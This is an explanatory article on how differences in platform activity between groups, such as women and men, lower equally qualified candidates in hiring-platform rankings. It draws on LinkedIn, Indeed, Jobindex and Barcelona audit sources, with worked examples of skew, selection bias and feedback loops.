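# How Unequal Activity on Hiring Platforms Affects Which Candidates Employers See

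## How do hiring platforms choose which candidates an employer sees?

Hiring platforms are websites and apps where employers look for workers and workers look for jobs. Some, such as LinkedIn, are professional networks whose members keep a career profile whether or not they want a new job. Others are job boards such as Indeed, public employment services, or marketplaces for freelance work and single shifts. Many let employers search for candidates as well as advertise jobs. A search can return far more matches than anyone will read, so a model called a ranker scores each candidate and sorts the list by score.

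Rankers use what people have written about their careers. Many also use activity, which is anything a person does on the platform that leaves data, such as visiting, applying, replying, adding profile entries or making connections. Average activity can differ between groups, such as women and men or older and younger workers. This difference is called an activity gap. If a ranker ranks more active people higher, equally qualified members of the less active group can appear lower in the list or not at all.

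### What LinkedIn found

In June 2021, MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* reported that LinkedIn had discovered years earlier that its matching algorithms gave biased results. The algorithms ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a position or answer a recruiter, and the system referred more men than women for open roles. The magazine attributed this to men often pursuing new openings more aggressively.

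John Jersin, a former vice president of product management at LinkedIn, said the company kept name, age, gender and race out of its algorithms' inputs. His team found that the algorithms could still pick up gendered patterns of behaviour. Men were more likely to apply for jobs that asked for more experience than they had, while women tended to apply only where their qualifications matched the requirements. Men also listed more skills, including ones they had mastered less well, and engaged more aggressively with recruiters. The algorithms adjusted their recommendations to these differences, which disadvantaged women. Jersin gave the example of a system recommending "more senior jobs to one group of people than another" when both were equally qualified.

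A ranker can produce this result without a gender field, by using any other field on which women and men differ. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), a technical paper from LinkedIn, mentions "redundant encoding of protected attributes" (other data carrying the same information as gender) among the reasons why it is hard to remove bias from training data.

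Geyik and colleagues report a gender disparity in LinkedIn's rankings but, unlike Jersin, do not attribute it to activity in the main text of their paper. In a 2018 experiment, recruiters who saw the uncorrected ranking got a gender-representative list in only 33% of searches. A representative list matches the gender mix of the qualified pool, which is everyone on the platform who meets the recruiter's search criteria. Geyik and colleagues do not say which gender was underrepresented. On the cause, they make only the general point that models trained on data with existing social biases can learn those biases.

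Their test is also strict. A list passes only if, at every cut-off from the top down, each gender has at least its share of the places, rounded down to a whole number. A randomly ordered list from an evenly split pool would almost never pass, because it would need equal numbers of each gender after every second name. The 33% figure is therefore weak evidence of how far the lists were from proportional.

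Jersin's explanation is a former executive's recollection, published in 2021, three years after LinkedIn introduced a correction, and it includes no figures. It is plausible and fits what is known about the ranker, but neither the interview nor the paper contains an analysis linking the measured disparity to activity.

### One search, step by step

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) used LinkedIn's publications to piece together how LinkedIn Recruiter, the product employers use to search LinkedIn's members and write to them, handles a search. Their example is a recruiter at a technology company in New York who wants someone nearby with Python skills and at least three years' experience in management. They warn that some of the publications are several years old and that LinkedIn may have changed the system since.

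The recruiter's filters and keywords form a query, which LinkedIn's search engine, Galene, compares with the titles, skills and employment history on members' profiles. The index covers hundreds of millions of people, so LinkedIn splits it across many machines and sends the query to all of them at once. The matching profiles make up the "qualified" pool, though Galene can't check how well those people do their jobs.

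The platform then scores the matches. Running the best model on everyone would take too much computation, so a first ranker scores the matches and passes the top slice to a second ranker, which scores them again. Candidates are listed from highest to lowest score, with some adjustments. LinkedIn, for instance, may remove people who already work at the recruiter's company, and since 2018 it has also adjusted the order for gender. The recruiter sees 25 names per page.

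According to Behzad and colleagues, the score combines an estimate of whether the candidate is qualified for the query with an estimate of whether they are willing to respond, called responsiveness. Platforms include responsiveness to keep recruiters satisfied, since a perfect candidate who never answers is no more useful to them than an unqualified one who does. If a ranker simply multiplied the two estimates, for example, a candidate with 0.9 for qualification and 0.3 for responsiveness would score 0.27. Despite being better qualified, that candidate would rank below one with 0.6 and 0.5, who would score 0.30.

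A ranker learns to make its estimates from past cases, each with a recorded outcome called the label. The ideal label for a hiring system would be a job offer that the candidate accepted, but *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018), an earlier paper by the company's engineers, explains that data on offers may be missing or arrive late. The engineers instead optimised for the chance that a candidate would receive a recruiter's message (LinkedIn calls it an InMail) and answer it positively. Geyik and colleagues describe the 2018 ranker as one optimised for "the likelihood of making a successful hire", but it seems that in practice a positive reply stood in for a hire. With such a label, a candidate's willingness to respond would affect the score even if nobody had set out to include it.

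Other platforms choose other labels, and applications are the commonest. Most matching engines, Jersin told MIT Technology Review, aim to generate applications.

### The data behind the score

Jersin sorted the inputs of these systems into three kinds:

- what users tell the platform directly, such as job titles, skills and location;
- what the platform attributes to them because people with similar skills, experience and interests have it;
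- behavioural data, such as how often someone answers messages or interacts with job postings.

These categories overlap. A list of skills is information that the user provides, but deciding how many skills to list is behaviour. Jersin's remark about men's skill lists concerns that decision.

Platforms seldom publish enough to show how much weight behaviour carries relative to qualifications. *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (2017) gives some evidence from a LinkedIn tool that lets a recruiter name an ideal candidate and then finds similar people. LinkedIn's engineers measured how closely each input correlated, within a search, with the label (the outcome being predicted). The four strongest inputs all concerned qualifications. Similarity of career path came first, followed by two measures of similarity in skills and a match on job title. The fifth was the result's historical click-through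 rate, which is how often people had clicked on it when it appeared. That rate records the searchers' behaviour rather than the candidate's, and it depends on where earlier rankings had placed the person.

### Which activity signals platforms say they use

In 2016, LinkedIn Recruiter already let recruiters sort search results by how likely candidates were to respond, according to the Society for Human Resource Management's *5 LinkedIn Recruiter Hacks to Save Time*. The ranking drew on candidates' ties to the recruiter's company, past recruiting activity and aggregated job-seeking behaviour. A LinkedIn employee advised recruiters to message the people at the top first.

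Hiring Assistant 2, the AI agent for recruiters that LinkedIn announced in the autumn of 2026, indicates how receptive a candidate might be. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*, the signals are the candidate's engagement with the platform, past responsiveness to InMails, and use of the "Open to Work" setting, which members turn on to show that they want a job. Hutchinson describes an indicator shown to recruiters rather than an input to the order of the list, though a recruiter in a hurry may treat it much the same way. The agent also remembers what a recruiter has hired for before and narrows its suggestions accordingly.

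LinkedIn said in its press release that more than 20,000 companies use its hiring agents and that existing English-language customers will get the new version from November 2026. It also advertised that recruiters using the assistant find qualified matches while reviewing 83% fewer profiles. That is a sales figure, but if it is roughly right, recruiters using the assistant are much less likely than before to read the profile of a candidate a little way down the list.

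Indeed is more explicit about activity. Employers who want to approach candidates can use its Smart Sourcing product, which draws on more than 345 million profiles. *Recruit Smarter, Not Harder, with the AI Efficiency of Indeed Smart Sourcing* (McLellan, 2024), an article on the company's own site, says that matches are based on how well the wording of the résumé fits the job post, what the job seeker has searched for on Indeed, and how recently they visited. Indeed's guide for employers adds that matched candidates have been active on the site in the last 30 days and have agreed to let employers contact them. Someone who last logged in six weeks ago therefore won't appear in the matches, whatever their résumé contains. Employers can still look for that person through an ordinary search, although subscribers to the more expensive plan can filter that by recent activity too. A newer Indeed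 page, for employers in India, describes AI tools that take "recency and engagement" into account and learn from which candidates an employer views, contacts and moves forward.

Smaller platforms do similar things. RippleMatch, a recruiting service, gives candidates a responsiveness index. Recruiters see it as a "likely to respond" label on candidates' cards and can filter by it. According to RippleMatch's *What is the responsiveness filter?*, the index is based on previous interactions with the candidate, and people who are more active on the platform and reply more often are rated as more likely to respond.

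Little is public about how other platforms choose candidates. In 2021 Derek Kan, Monster's vice president of product management, confirmed to MIT Technology Review that the job board used behavioural data in its recommendations. Ian Siegel, ZipRecruiter's chief executive, said that its algorithms classified people by 64 types of information, not including names, but declined to give details, citing intellectual property. Candidates on either site could not work out from these statements how much a month's absence would reduce their visibility to employers.

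### Jobs shown to candidates

Platforms rank jobs for job seekers as well as candidates for employers. Activity has an even more obvious role in ranking jobs, because the ranker is designed to predict which jobs a particular person will click.

Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, describe the job search that LinkedIn members use. A retrieval stage collects jobs close in meaning to the query, and a small language model then reorders the top 250 by predicted relevance and predicted engagement. The engagement labels include clicking on a job, applying for it, shortlisting it and dismissing it. In the engineers' tuned weighting, clicks and applications make up 80% of the total. They also measured how a member's profile and history affect the chance that the model scores a job the member clicked above one the member did not. Adding profile text raised this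 chance from 0.616 to 0.640, and adding a record of the jobs the member had recently interacted with raised it further, to 0.653.

Indeed's *Distilling Long-Tail User Behavior into Scalable Embeddings for Job Search* (2026) describes a method for compressing each job seeker's history of searches, clicks, saved jobs and applications into a fixed-length list of numbers that the site's other models can reuse.

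The order in which a platform shows jobs to candidates affects the order in which it shows candidates to employers. People mostly apply for jobs they come across, and what they search for, open and apply for becomes part of the record that employer-facing tools use. McLellan, for example, lists job seekers' search activity as a basis for Indeed's matches for employers. This connection also explains why Jersin could use an example about recommending jobs to illustrate a problem with referring candidates. If the system shows a woman fewer senior posts, she will probably apply for fewer of them, and recruiters hiring for senior posts will be less likely to find her name near the top.

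The way a platform matches candidates with employers also affects how active those candidates are. According to Indeed, matched candidates who are invited by an employer are 17 times more likely to apply than job seekers who only see the job in search. Much of that gap must come from which candidates employers choose to invite. But invitations still prompt activity, and people left out of the matching get fewer of them.

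### Judging a ranked list

Researchers who ask whether a list treats groups fairly rely on a handful of terms.

**Exposure** is the attention a candidate can expect from recruiters based on their place in the list. If 1,000 recruiters run the same search, and 900 read the first name but only 50 reach the ninetieth, the first place has 18 times the exposure of the ninetieth.

**Position bias** is the tendency of users to look at and choose results near the top of a list, whatever their quality. If the candidates in places 2 and 60 were swapped, the one who moved up would get more messages with the same profile. This bias also makes data from real platforms harder to interpret. Geyik and colleagues tested their methods on simulated lists partly because it is hard to tell from real logs whether a candidate got a response because of their quality or their rank.

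**Skew** measures how far a group's share of the top results departs from a target share. It is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second, so that 0 means parity and a negative value means under-representation. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women match a search, which sets the target for men at 40%. If the top 100 contains only 20 men, their skew is ln(0.20/0.40), or about −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

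Before LinkedIn's correction, the worse-off gender in each search had an average skew of −0.259 in the top 100, or about 77% of its target share under the paper's stated definition. If the paper's mix-up of logarithm bases also affected the measurements, the figure would be 55%. Because the skew is measured for whichever gender is underrepresented in each search, some shortfall would appear by chance, and the average cannot show whether that gender was usually women.

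The target share is where the two main ideas of fairness part ways.

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of qualifications. If women are half of a platform's members, they must be half of the top results in a search for welders, even if few of the platform's welders are women.

**Equal opportunity** requires qualified candidates from each group to be selected at the same rate. If 600 men and 400 women match a search for welders, a top 100 with 60 men and 40 women satisfies it, since one in ten of each group is selected.

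LinkedIn used the qualified pool as its target, which Geyik and colleagues present as a rough equivalent of equal opportunity. It is rough because it depends on whether candidates match the recruiter's criteria, not on whether they are actually qualified. A welder who never put the word "welder" on her profile is missing from the pool, so a list can fully meet the target without her.

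## How does a difference in activity turn into a difference in ranking?

An activity gap can lower a group's ranking in five ways. Activity may be one of the ranker's inputs, or it may be the label, in which case the ranker learns to predict who will reply rather than who could do the job. Less active people leave fewer records for a ranker to learn from. Their thinner profiles and smaller networks can keep them out of the qualified pool. Candidates whom employers rarely see may also use the platform less, which prolongs the gap. All five can operate on the same platform, and none requires a gender field in the data.

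### Activity as an input

Activity affects ranking most directly when the ranker rewards recent use. *Dynamic Candidate Pool Retrieval and Ranking* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a LinkedIn patent application, describes a "response score" that estimates how likely a member is to answer a message about a job. Its possible inputs include when the member last logged in, how often they log in, how complete their profile looks, and how often they answer people outside their connections. The score could be calculated with machine learning or a simple points system.

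The patent application describes three ways to use the score. The platform could remove everyone who scores below a threshold after running a search, remove them before the search, or weigh the score together with relevance, so that a very responsive member gets into the results with a weaker match. The application doesn't show that the company built any of these, but SHRM reported that recruiters could sort LinkedIn results to prioritise the people most likely to respond.

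The job board CareerBuilder put a simple formula into use. Korayem, Aljadda and Grainger (2016), in *Macro-optimization of email recommendation response rates*, gave each job seeker an Activity Score:

Activity Score = 1 − (days since last activity ÷ 90)

CareerBuilder counted searching for a job, applying for one and updating a résumé as activity, and excluded anyone inactive for more than 90 days. It used the score to decide who would get emails about vacancies, not to rank candidates for employers, but a ranker could use the same calculation. Of two accountants with identical careers, one who searched for jobs yesterday would score 0.99, while one who stopped looking 60 days ago, when her father fell ill, would score 0.33.

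An invented example shows what a rule like this does to groups. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women match a search and are equally qualified. On this platform 40% of the men and 25% of the women are active, which makes 200 active men and 125 active women. The ranker lists active people first and orders them by something unrelated to gender. Men make up 200 of the 325 active people, or 61.5%, so the top 100 will hold about 62 men and 38 women. Women are half of the qualified pool, and their skew is ln(0.385/0.50), or about −0.26. (LinkedIn's measured average before its correction, −0.259, is almost the same number, but that is a coincidence, since the activity rates here are made up.)

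The ranker treats all active candidates alike, so active men and active women each have a 31% chance of a place in the top 100. The 300 inactive men and 375 inactive women have no chance. Over the whole qualified pool, 12.3% of the men and 7.7% of the women get a place, so the list fails equal opportunity even though no step in the procedure distinguishes between men and women.

### Activity as the label

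A platform can reward activity even if it leaves logins out of its ranking model's inputs, because the outcome the model is trained to predict may itself be a form of activity. LinkedIn's training label, for example, is a positive reply to a recruiter. The company's 2018 paper, *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn*, calls this an "inMail Accept" and evaluates a ranking by the share of top-ranked candidates who received a message and accepted it.

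A newer LinkedIn system works similarly. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates both how well a recruiter and candidate match and how likely the candidate is to reply. Its negative examples, from which it learns what a bad result looks like, are recruiter-candidate pairs with no reply.

Silence is ambiguous, however. A candidate may not want the job, may not suit it, or may not have opened LinkedIn for a month. Researchers who study recommender systems in general have a compact way to write this problem down. As Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, explain, observed feedback is the product of exposure and relevance:

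Y = O × R

Here O is 1 if the person saw the item and R is 1 if the item suited them. A recorded 0 can therefore mean that the item was unsuitable or that the person never saw it. For a recruiter's message, O would be 1 if the candidate read it.

Suppose recruiters message 100 male and 100 female electricians about a job, and half of each group would say yes if they read the message. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women read it, the platform records 30 positive replies from men and 20 from women. A ranker trained on those replies will learn that people with profiles like the men's are 1.5 times as likely to reply positively. Both groups are equally interested in the job, so the whole difference comes from how often they check their messages.

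More data would not solve this. The platform in the example already has the outcome of every message, but that outcome is the wrong measure for finding people who are suitable and interested.

Silence is also very common. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025 (someone contacted for two jobs counts twice). About 15% answered positively, 14% answered negatively and 71% did not answer. Jobindex trained its candidate recommender on such feedback, although Kaya and Bogers do not say how it treated silence. If a platform with these figures counted silence as a refusal, about five in six of its negative examples would be candidates who had not answered.

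Training on replies gets recruiters more replies, which gives platforms a good reason to do it. When Liu and colleagues tested their new system on live traffic, accepted messages rose by 3.0% and replies by 2.7%.

Their fairness check was less informative. It covered a different prediction, the chance that a member will apply for a job, and compared how well the model separated applications from non-applications within groups such as women and men who urgently wanted work. The results were similar across groups, but this measure depends only on the order of scores inside each group. If someone subtracted the same amount from every woman's score, the model would separate women's applications from their non-applications equally well, even though women would rank lower in a combined list. The check also treats applications as the correct outcome, so it can't test whether applying is a good stand-in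 for being suitable.

### Fewer training examples

LinkedIn trained its recruiter search on recruiters' actions on the search results they saw and on candidates' replies to recruiters' messages, according to its 2018 paper, *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*. A candidate who never appeared in the results contributes nothing to the training data.

Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, distinguish two sources of differences in activity in recommender systems generally. Users choose what to interact with, and the system chooses what to show them. Both occur in hiring. A nurse who hasn't logged in since spring has chosen not to send applications. Another nurse gets no messages because the ranker placed her on page 12 of the results.

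LinkedIn has described the problem in its feature that suggests people to connect with (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020, *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*). Less active members, whom LinkedIn calls infrequent members, usually appear less often in the training data as the people being recommended. Nandy and colleagues warned that the model could become biased against them and that the bias could grow over time. LinkedIn tested a correction.

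The way a company builds its negative examples can further disadvantage inactive candidates. The job matcher in *conSultantBERT* (2021) learned from 274,407 pairs of résumés and vacancies. A pair was positive if a recruiter and a job seeker had any contact, such as a phone call, an interview or an offer. Most negative pairs came from job seekers who had submitted a profile and been rejected by a recruiter without any contact. The developers drew another 38,004 negative pairs at random from the pool of job seekers. Someone who had neither submitted a profile for a vacancy nor had contact with a recruiter could therefore enter the data only as a randomly drawn example of a poor match.

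### What the ranker learns from incomplete records

Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias. To state it precisely, let X be the information the platform has about a candidate, such as job titles, skills and location. Let Y be 1 if the candidate would answer a recruiter's message positively, and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the platform has recorded the candidate's outcome, and 0 otherwise.

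The platform aims to estimate P(Y | X), the chance of a positive answer among all candidates with profile X. It can only learn from recorded cases, so it instead estimates P(Y | X, S=1), the chance among candidates with profile X whose outcome it recorded.

The two are equal when, among people with the same X, being recorded is unrelated to Y. If a platform messaged a random third of all matching candidates, the records would be incomplete but not misleading. A smaller group would have fewer records, so its estimates would be less precise but not biased.

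When being recorded does go together with the answer, the size of the error follows from splitting P(Y=1 | X) into its recorded and unrecorded parts:

P(Y=1 | X, S=1) − P(Y=1 | X) = P(S=0 | X) × [P(Y=1 | X, S=1) − P(Y=1 | X, S=0)]

The error is the share of people with no record multiplied by the difference between people with a record and people without one. It varies by group if either quantity does. An activity gap changes the share with no record, so it is enough to make the error larger for one group than for another.

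Whether the error hurts the less active group depends on whether it is positive or negative. Suppose the platform has records for 80% of the men and 50% of the women with a certain profile, and that women and men behave alike within each category.

| | Recorded people who would say yes | Unrecorded people who would say yes | True rate, men | True rate, women | Rate the ranker learns for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
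| Unrecorded people are less interested | 30% | 10% | 26% | 20% | 30% |
| Unrecorded people are more interested | 20% | 30% | 22% | 25% | 20% |

If unrecorded people are less interested, the ranker overestimates women by ten points and men by four, so the missing records help women. If unrecorded people are more interested, perhaps because recruiters seldom write to them and they welcome a message, the ranker underestimates women by five points and men by two. Women with this profile should then rank slightly above men, but the ranker places them level with men.

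A group with fewer records will not always get lower scores. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) say in their survey of the field, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, that over-representing frequent users in training data leads to "rich-get-richer dynamics". That is reasonable to expect where a ranker also rewards activity directly, but missing records alone do not guarantee it.

The problem is worse for profiles with no records. If P(S=1 | X) is 0, P(Y | X, S=1) is undefined, and the ranker has to guess from people with other profiles. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues make this point about search results in general in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020). Users see only the top of a list, and a relevant result below the cut-off has no chance of a click, so nothing in the data can raise its position.

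Being left out of the results is different from position bias. Some recruiters will still reach a candidate in place 60, and a platform that knows how attention falls with rank can adjust for that. But LinkedIn's cheaper search product, Recruiter Lite, shows at most 1,000 results per query, according to Behzad and colleagues, so no recruiter using it will see the candidate in place 1,001 through that query. Methods that reweight existing records cannot help a candidate who has none, though a platform can create records by deliberately showing some candidates it would otherwise leave out.

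### Thin profiles and small networks

The search finds candidates by what their profiles say before a ranker scores them. Suppose two data analysts both use Python every day. One lists it among her skills, but the other last edited her profile four years ago, when she worked mostly in spreadsheets. A recruiter who filters for Python will find only the first, and adjusting the scores can't help the second because she was never scored.

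Fabris and colleagues illustrate this with an invented story, which they consider plausible, about a migrant mother looking for work in hospitality. Her profile enters a shared database through a public employment service. Someone filled it in hastily, so it lacks details, which lowers her position whenever she matches a recruiter's search. The date of her last login lowers it further. Both disadvantages have the same origin, since platforms tend to hold detailed profiles for regular users and sparse ones for everyone else.

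Connections can matter as much as profile text. Recruiter Lite restricts searches to the recruiter's third-degree network, meaning people no more than three links away. Others may appear in the results, but only as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member" whom the recruiter can't view or contact. Behzad and colleagues estimated that such a search can reach about 4.5 million people (200 × 160 × 140), assuming that each member has 200 connections and that 20% of second-degree and 30% of third-degree connections overlap. By the same arithmetic, a candidate with 100 connections instead of 200 is within reach of about half as many recruiters.

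LinkedIn has said that the strength of members' networks could directly affect their professional opportunities (VentureBeat, *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*). Fabris and colleagues write that members of minorities tend to be less central in networks where people mostly connect with others like themselves, and that models that suggest new connections can entrench this.

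Audits are also most likely to miss exclusion from the pool, because they usually calculate the target share from the pool itself. If 100 of the women in the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women leave out the skill that the recruiter filters for, the pool holds 500 men and 400 women, and the target share for women is 44%. A top 100 with 56 men and 44 women then has a skew of about 0 and passes the test, but women's skew is −0.13 when measured against everyone who can do the job.

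*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, found practically nobody aged 55 or over on the agency's platform, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's active workforce. The auditors could not establish why. Older people may never have registered, recruiters' searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. The finding therefore provides little evidence about activity, but any comparison of older and younger candidates on the platform would be meaningless.

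### Rankings that change later activity

Unlike the first four paths, the last one runs from ranking to activity. Fabris and colleagues describe a loop in which minority job seekers get worse service from a platform, use it less, and so become rarer in the training data, which makes the service worse again.

CareerBuilder's emails show how an ordinary business decision can set up such a loop. The emails were meant to bring back people who had left the site. When CareerBuilder began choosing recipients by their Activity Score and recommending a wider range of jobs, it sent about 70% fewer emails and got 50% more applications. This was an improvement for the company and for most recipients. But under the 90-day rule, someone who had been away for four months no longer got the email that might have brought them back.

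Whether a loop like this makes the gap grow depends on the details. In the invented example, the top 100 after the first search holds 61.5 men and 38.5 women on average. Suppose that 10% of the active people outside the top 100 then give up and become inactive.

| | Active men | Active women | Men's share of the active pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 125 | 61.5% |
| After one round, list in proportion to the active pool | 186.2 | 116.4 | 61.5% |
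| After one round, list of 75 men and 25 women | 187.5 | 115.0 | 62.0% |
| After ten rounds, list of 75 men and 25 women | 118.6 | 59.9 | 66.5% |

With a proportional list, men and women lose the same fraction of their active members, just under 7%. Men's share of the smaller pool therefore stays the same, and the next list will under-represent women by the same amount as the last one.

The second case assumes that the ranker has also learned to favour behaviour more typical of men, such as applying for jobs that ask for more experience than the applicant has. It lists 75 men and 25 women, so 125 active men and 100 active women miss out, and 12.5 men and 10 women give up. Men's share of active candidates rises by only half a point, to 62.0%, which would be hard to notice in real data. But if the ranker keeps listing 75 men, the share reaches 66.5% after ten rounds and gradually approaches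 75%, because eventually only the listed people stay active.

The example ignores that candidates also leave when they find jobs. If 10% of the people in the top 100 found jobs and stopped logging in, listed and unlisted people would drop out at the same rate, and men's share would stay at 61.5% even with 75 men on the list. So a feedback loop needs both a skewed list and a ranking that causes people at the bottom to leave faster than people at the top.

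### Why removing gender from the inputs does not help

Platforms often respond to concerns about bias by pointing out that their algorithms do not use gender. LinkedIn's algorithms did not use it either, but its former product chief told MIT Technology Review that they still picked up differences in behaviour.

In the invented example, the ranker that listed 62 men and 38 women used only whether each person was active. Deleting a gender field would therefore not change the scores or the list.

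If the label is a reply, the records will still show fewer replies from the less active group even if the field is deleted, and the ranker can link this to anything else on which the groups differ, such as former employers, part-time work or the length of the skills list. Deleting the field also doesn't create records for candidates whom no recruiter saw, add a missing skill to a profile, or bring back someone who has stopped using the site.

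Removing gender from a model's inputs can even increase the error. Suppose men who are keen to move send ten applications a month, while equally keen women choose more carefully and send five. A model given gender could learn both patterns, but one without it has to fit a single relationship between applications and keenness. Since most of the active people in its data are men, that relationship will be closer to the men's, and a keen woman who sends five applications will score about the same as a half-interested man.

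The Jobindex case comes close to a real test. In September 2021 the company stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender, and it removed names and photos from recruiters' search results. The recommender it introduced in 2023 compares only the text of the job advertisement with that of the CV. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names where people had not stated it. Women's chance of being among the 100 recommended candidates was 64% of men's. When the list was cut to the number of people recruiters contacted for each job, the figure was 70%.

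This is good evidence that hiding gender does not produce balanced recommendations, but weak evidence about activity. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos, in which case the cause would be prejudice in old decisions. They also compared recommendations with all searchable CVs, not just those that suited each job, so part of the gap may reflect which occupations were hiring. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because men were over-represented among the candidates recruiters contacted in 85% of 87 job categories.

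### Prejudice, activity and qualifications

Recruiter prejudice means treating a candidate differently because of the group they belong to. Researchers usually test for it by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the name or another sign of group membership. Fabris and colleagues cite such studies, in which employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones.

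A test that changes only a candidate's name would miss the effect of activity. In the invented example, the list is skewed before any recruiter opens it. If an auditor changed the name on one account from Emma to Edward and kept the same profile and login history, the account's rank would stay the same.

Differences in ranking can also reflect real differences in qualification. If women are 30% of the people who can do a job, a neutral ranker would put 30 women in the top 100. Differences of this size are common. At Jobindex, for example, 63.7% of the CVs in childcare belonged to women. These differences may have unfair causes, but the causes lie in schools, workplaces and homes, not in the ranking.

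In principle, three comparisons can tell these causes apart.

| What the auditor compares | Recruiter prejudice | Activity gap | Difference in qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same profile and activity under a male and a female name | Gap | No gap | No gap |
| Equally qualified men and women | Gap | Gap | No gap |
| All men and women on the platform | Gap | Gap | Gap |

In real data, the effects of prejudice and unequal activity are mixed together. Recruiters who write to fewer women produce fewer positive replies from women, and a ranker trained on replies will reproduce that prejudice even after the recruiters change their behavior. A candidate whose applications go unanswered because of her name may log in less, and her low activity will then hide the prejudice behind it. An auditor who compares only equally active people would find no gap there and miss the prejudice that reduced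 her activity.

Qualification is also hard to isolate, because platforms mostly infer it from profiles. If an analyst knows Python but never listed it on her profile, the data count her as unqualified for jobs that require it, so part of an activity gap can be mistaken for a difference in qualification.

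## Which groups are less active on hiring platforms, and by how much?

Most measured gaps are smaller than the one in the invented example above, where 40% of men and 25% of women were active, and they depend on the kind of activity. Women look at about as many job adverts as men but apply for fewer, and they have smaller networks on LinkedIn. On some platforms, though, women's share of users is slightly larger than their share of the workforce. There is little evidence on age, race and migration.

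Independent researchers have studied which jobs people apply for and how qualified they want to be before applying. Figures on profiles, replies to recruiters and network size come almost entirely from the platforms, and outsiders can't check them.

### Being registered

LinkedIn had more than 1.3 billion members in January 2026, according to LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026). This total does not show which groups are missing or how many members still log in. LinkedIn cautions in *Gender Equity in the Workplace* that its data depend on how members choose to use the site, which varies with professional, social and regional culture. A LinkedIn statistic about women therefore describes only women who joined and filled in a profile.

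*Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, offers a better test because the auditors could compare the agency's candidates with official labour force data. To fill an employer's vacancy, an analyst at the agency, Barcelona Activa, chooses filters and keywords, uses them to search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The auditors had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

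Women made up 51.5% of the candidates in these records and 47.6% of the city's labour force. This small difference may not reflect the number of women registered, because a woman whom analysts matched to ten vacancies counts ten times. The paper is also unclear about how many records lack the candidate's gender. It reports 24%, but also more than 240,000 records each for women and men, which would leave at most about 3% without a gender recorded.

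Despite the overall balance, women's representation on the platform differed widely between sectors. In real estate and architecture, women's share of candidates was 26 percentage points below their share of the sector's workforce. In engineering and the car industry it was 16 points below, while in logistics and trading it was almost 23 points above. The auditors matched the platform's sectors to the official ones only approximately, but gaps this large would probably remain with a better match. An employer looking for an engineer would find few women on this platform even before it ranked any candidates.

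The most extreme gap is by age. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the labour force but are effectively absent from the records. Candidates aged 16 to 54 broadly matched the workforce, and those aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. The auditors could not establish why the older group was missing, but the pattern looks more like a rule or a data problem than a difference in behaviour. If older people used the platform less, their numbers would probably fall gradually with age instead of dropping to nothing at 55.

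The audit is less useful on migration. Country of origin is missing from 14.5% of records, and the figures for people from outside the European Union are inconsistent. The paper lists 242 records for this group and reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, which would be less than one person.

Analysts shortlisted women on the platform less often than men for some jobs. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, they shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.0% and 11.9%. There was no significant gap in the lowest-paid jobs, and women were at no disadvantage in part-time ones. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, but there were only 285 records for this group.

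Candidates' preferences could explain some of the full-time gap, since a profile can mention that someone wants part-time work and an analyst may act on it. The auditors argue that preferences can't explain the gap because analysts, not candidates, did the matching. They also had no data on skills or experience. For unknown reasons, the overall gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the average shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%.

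*Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (Kim, Sawyer and Dunn, 2025) reports that women make up 42% of online freelancers, compared with 39.7% of the general labour market.

### Filling in a profile

There are hardly any public numbers on who completes their profile. The main evidence is a remark to MIT Technology Review by John Jersin, a former vice president of product management at LinkedIn, that men list more skills than women. He did not say how many more, in which countries, or whether the difference holds within an occupation.

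Platforms ask people what salary they expect, and JobLeads, a job search company, has published figures on its users' answers. According to BenefitsPRO's *Salary transparency cited as critical tool to close 9.5% gender expectation gap* (2026), the low end of the expected range averaged $72,282 for women and $79,906 for men. The high ends differed by 8%. The figures cover only JobLeads users and don't show whether the women and men had similar jobs. If they did have similar jobs, a platform that uses expected salary to judge seniority would place women below equally experienced men.

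### Sending applications

In 2019, LinkedIn reported that women and men viewed about the same number of jobs, but that women were 16% less likely to apply for a job they had viewed, according to Quartz's *LinkedIn finds women are less likely to apply for jobs*. At that rate, if a man applied for 100 jobs, a woman who viewed the same number of jobs as he did would apply for about 84.

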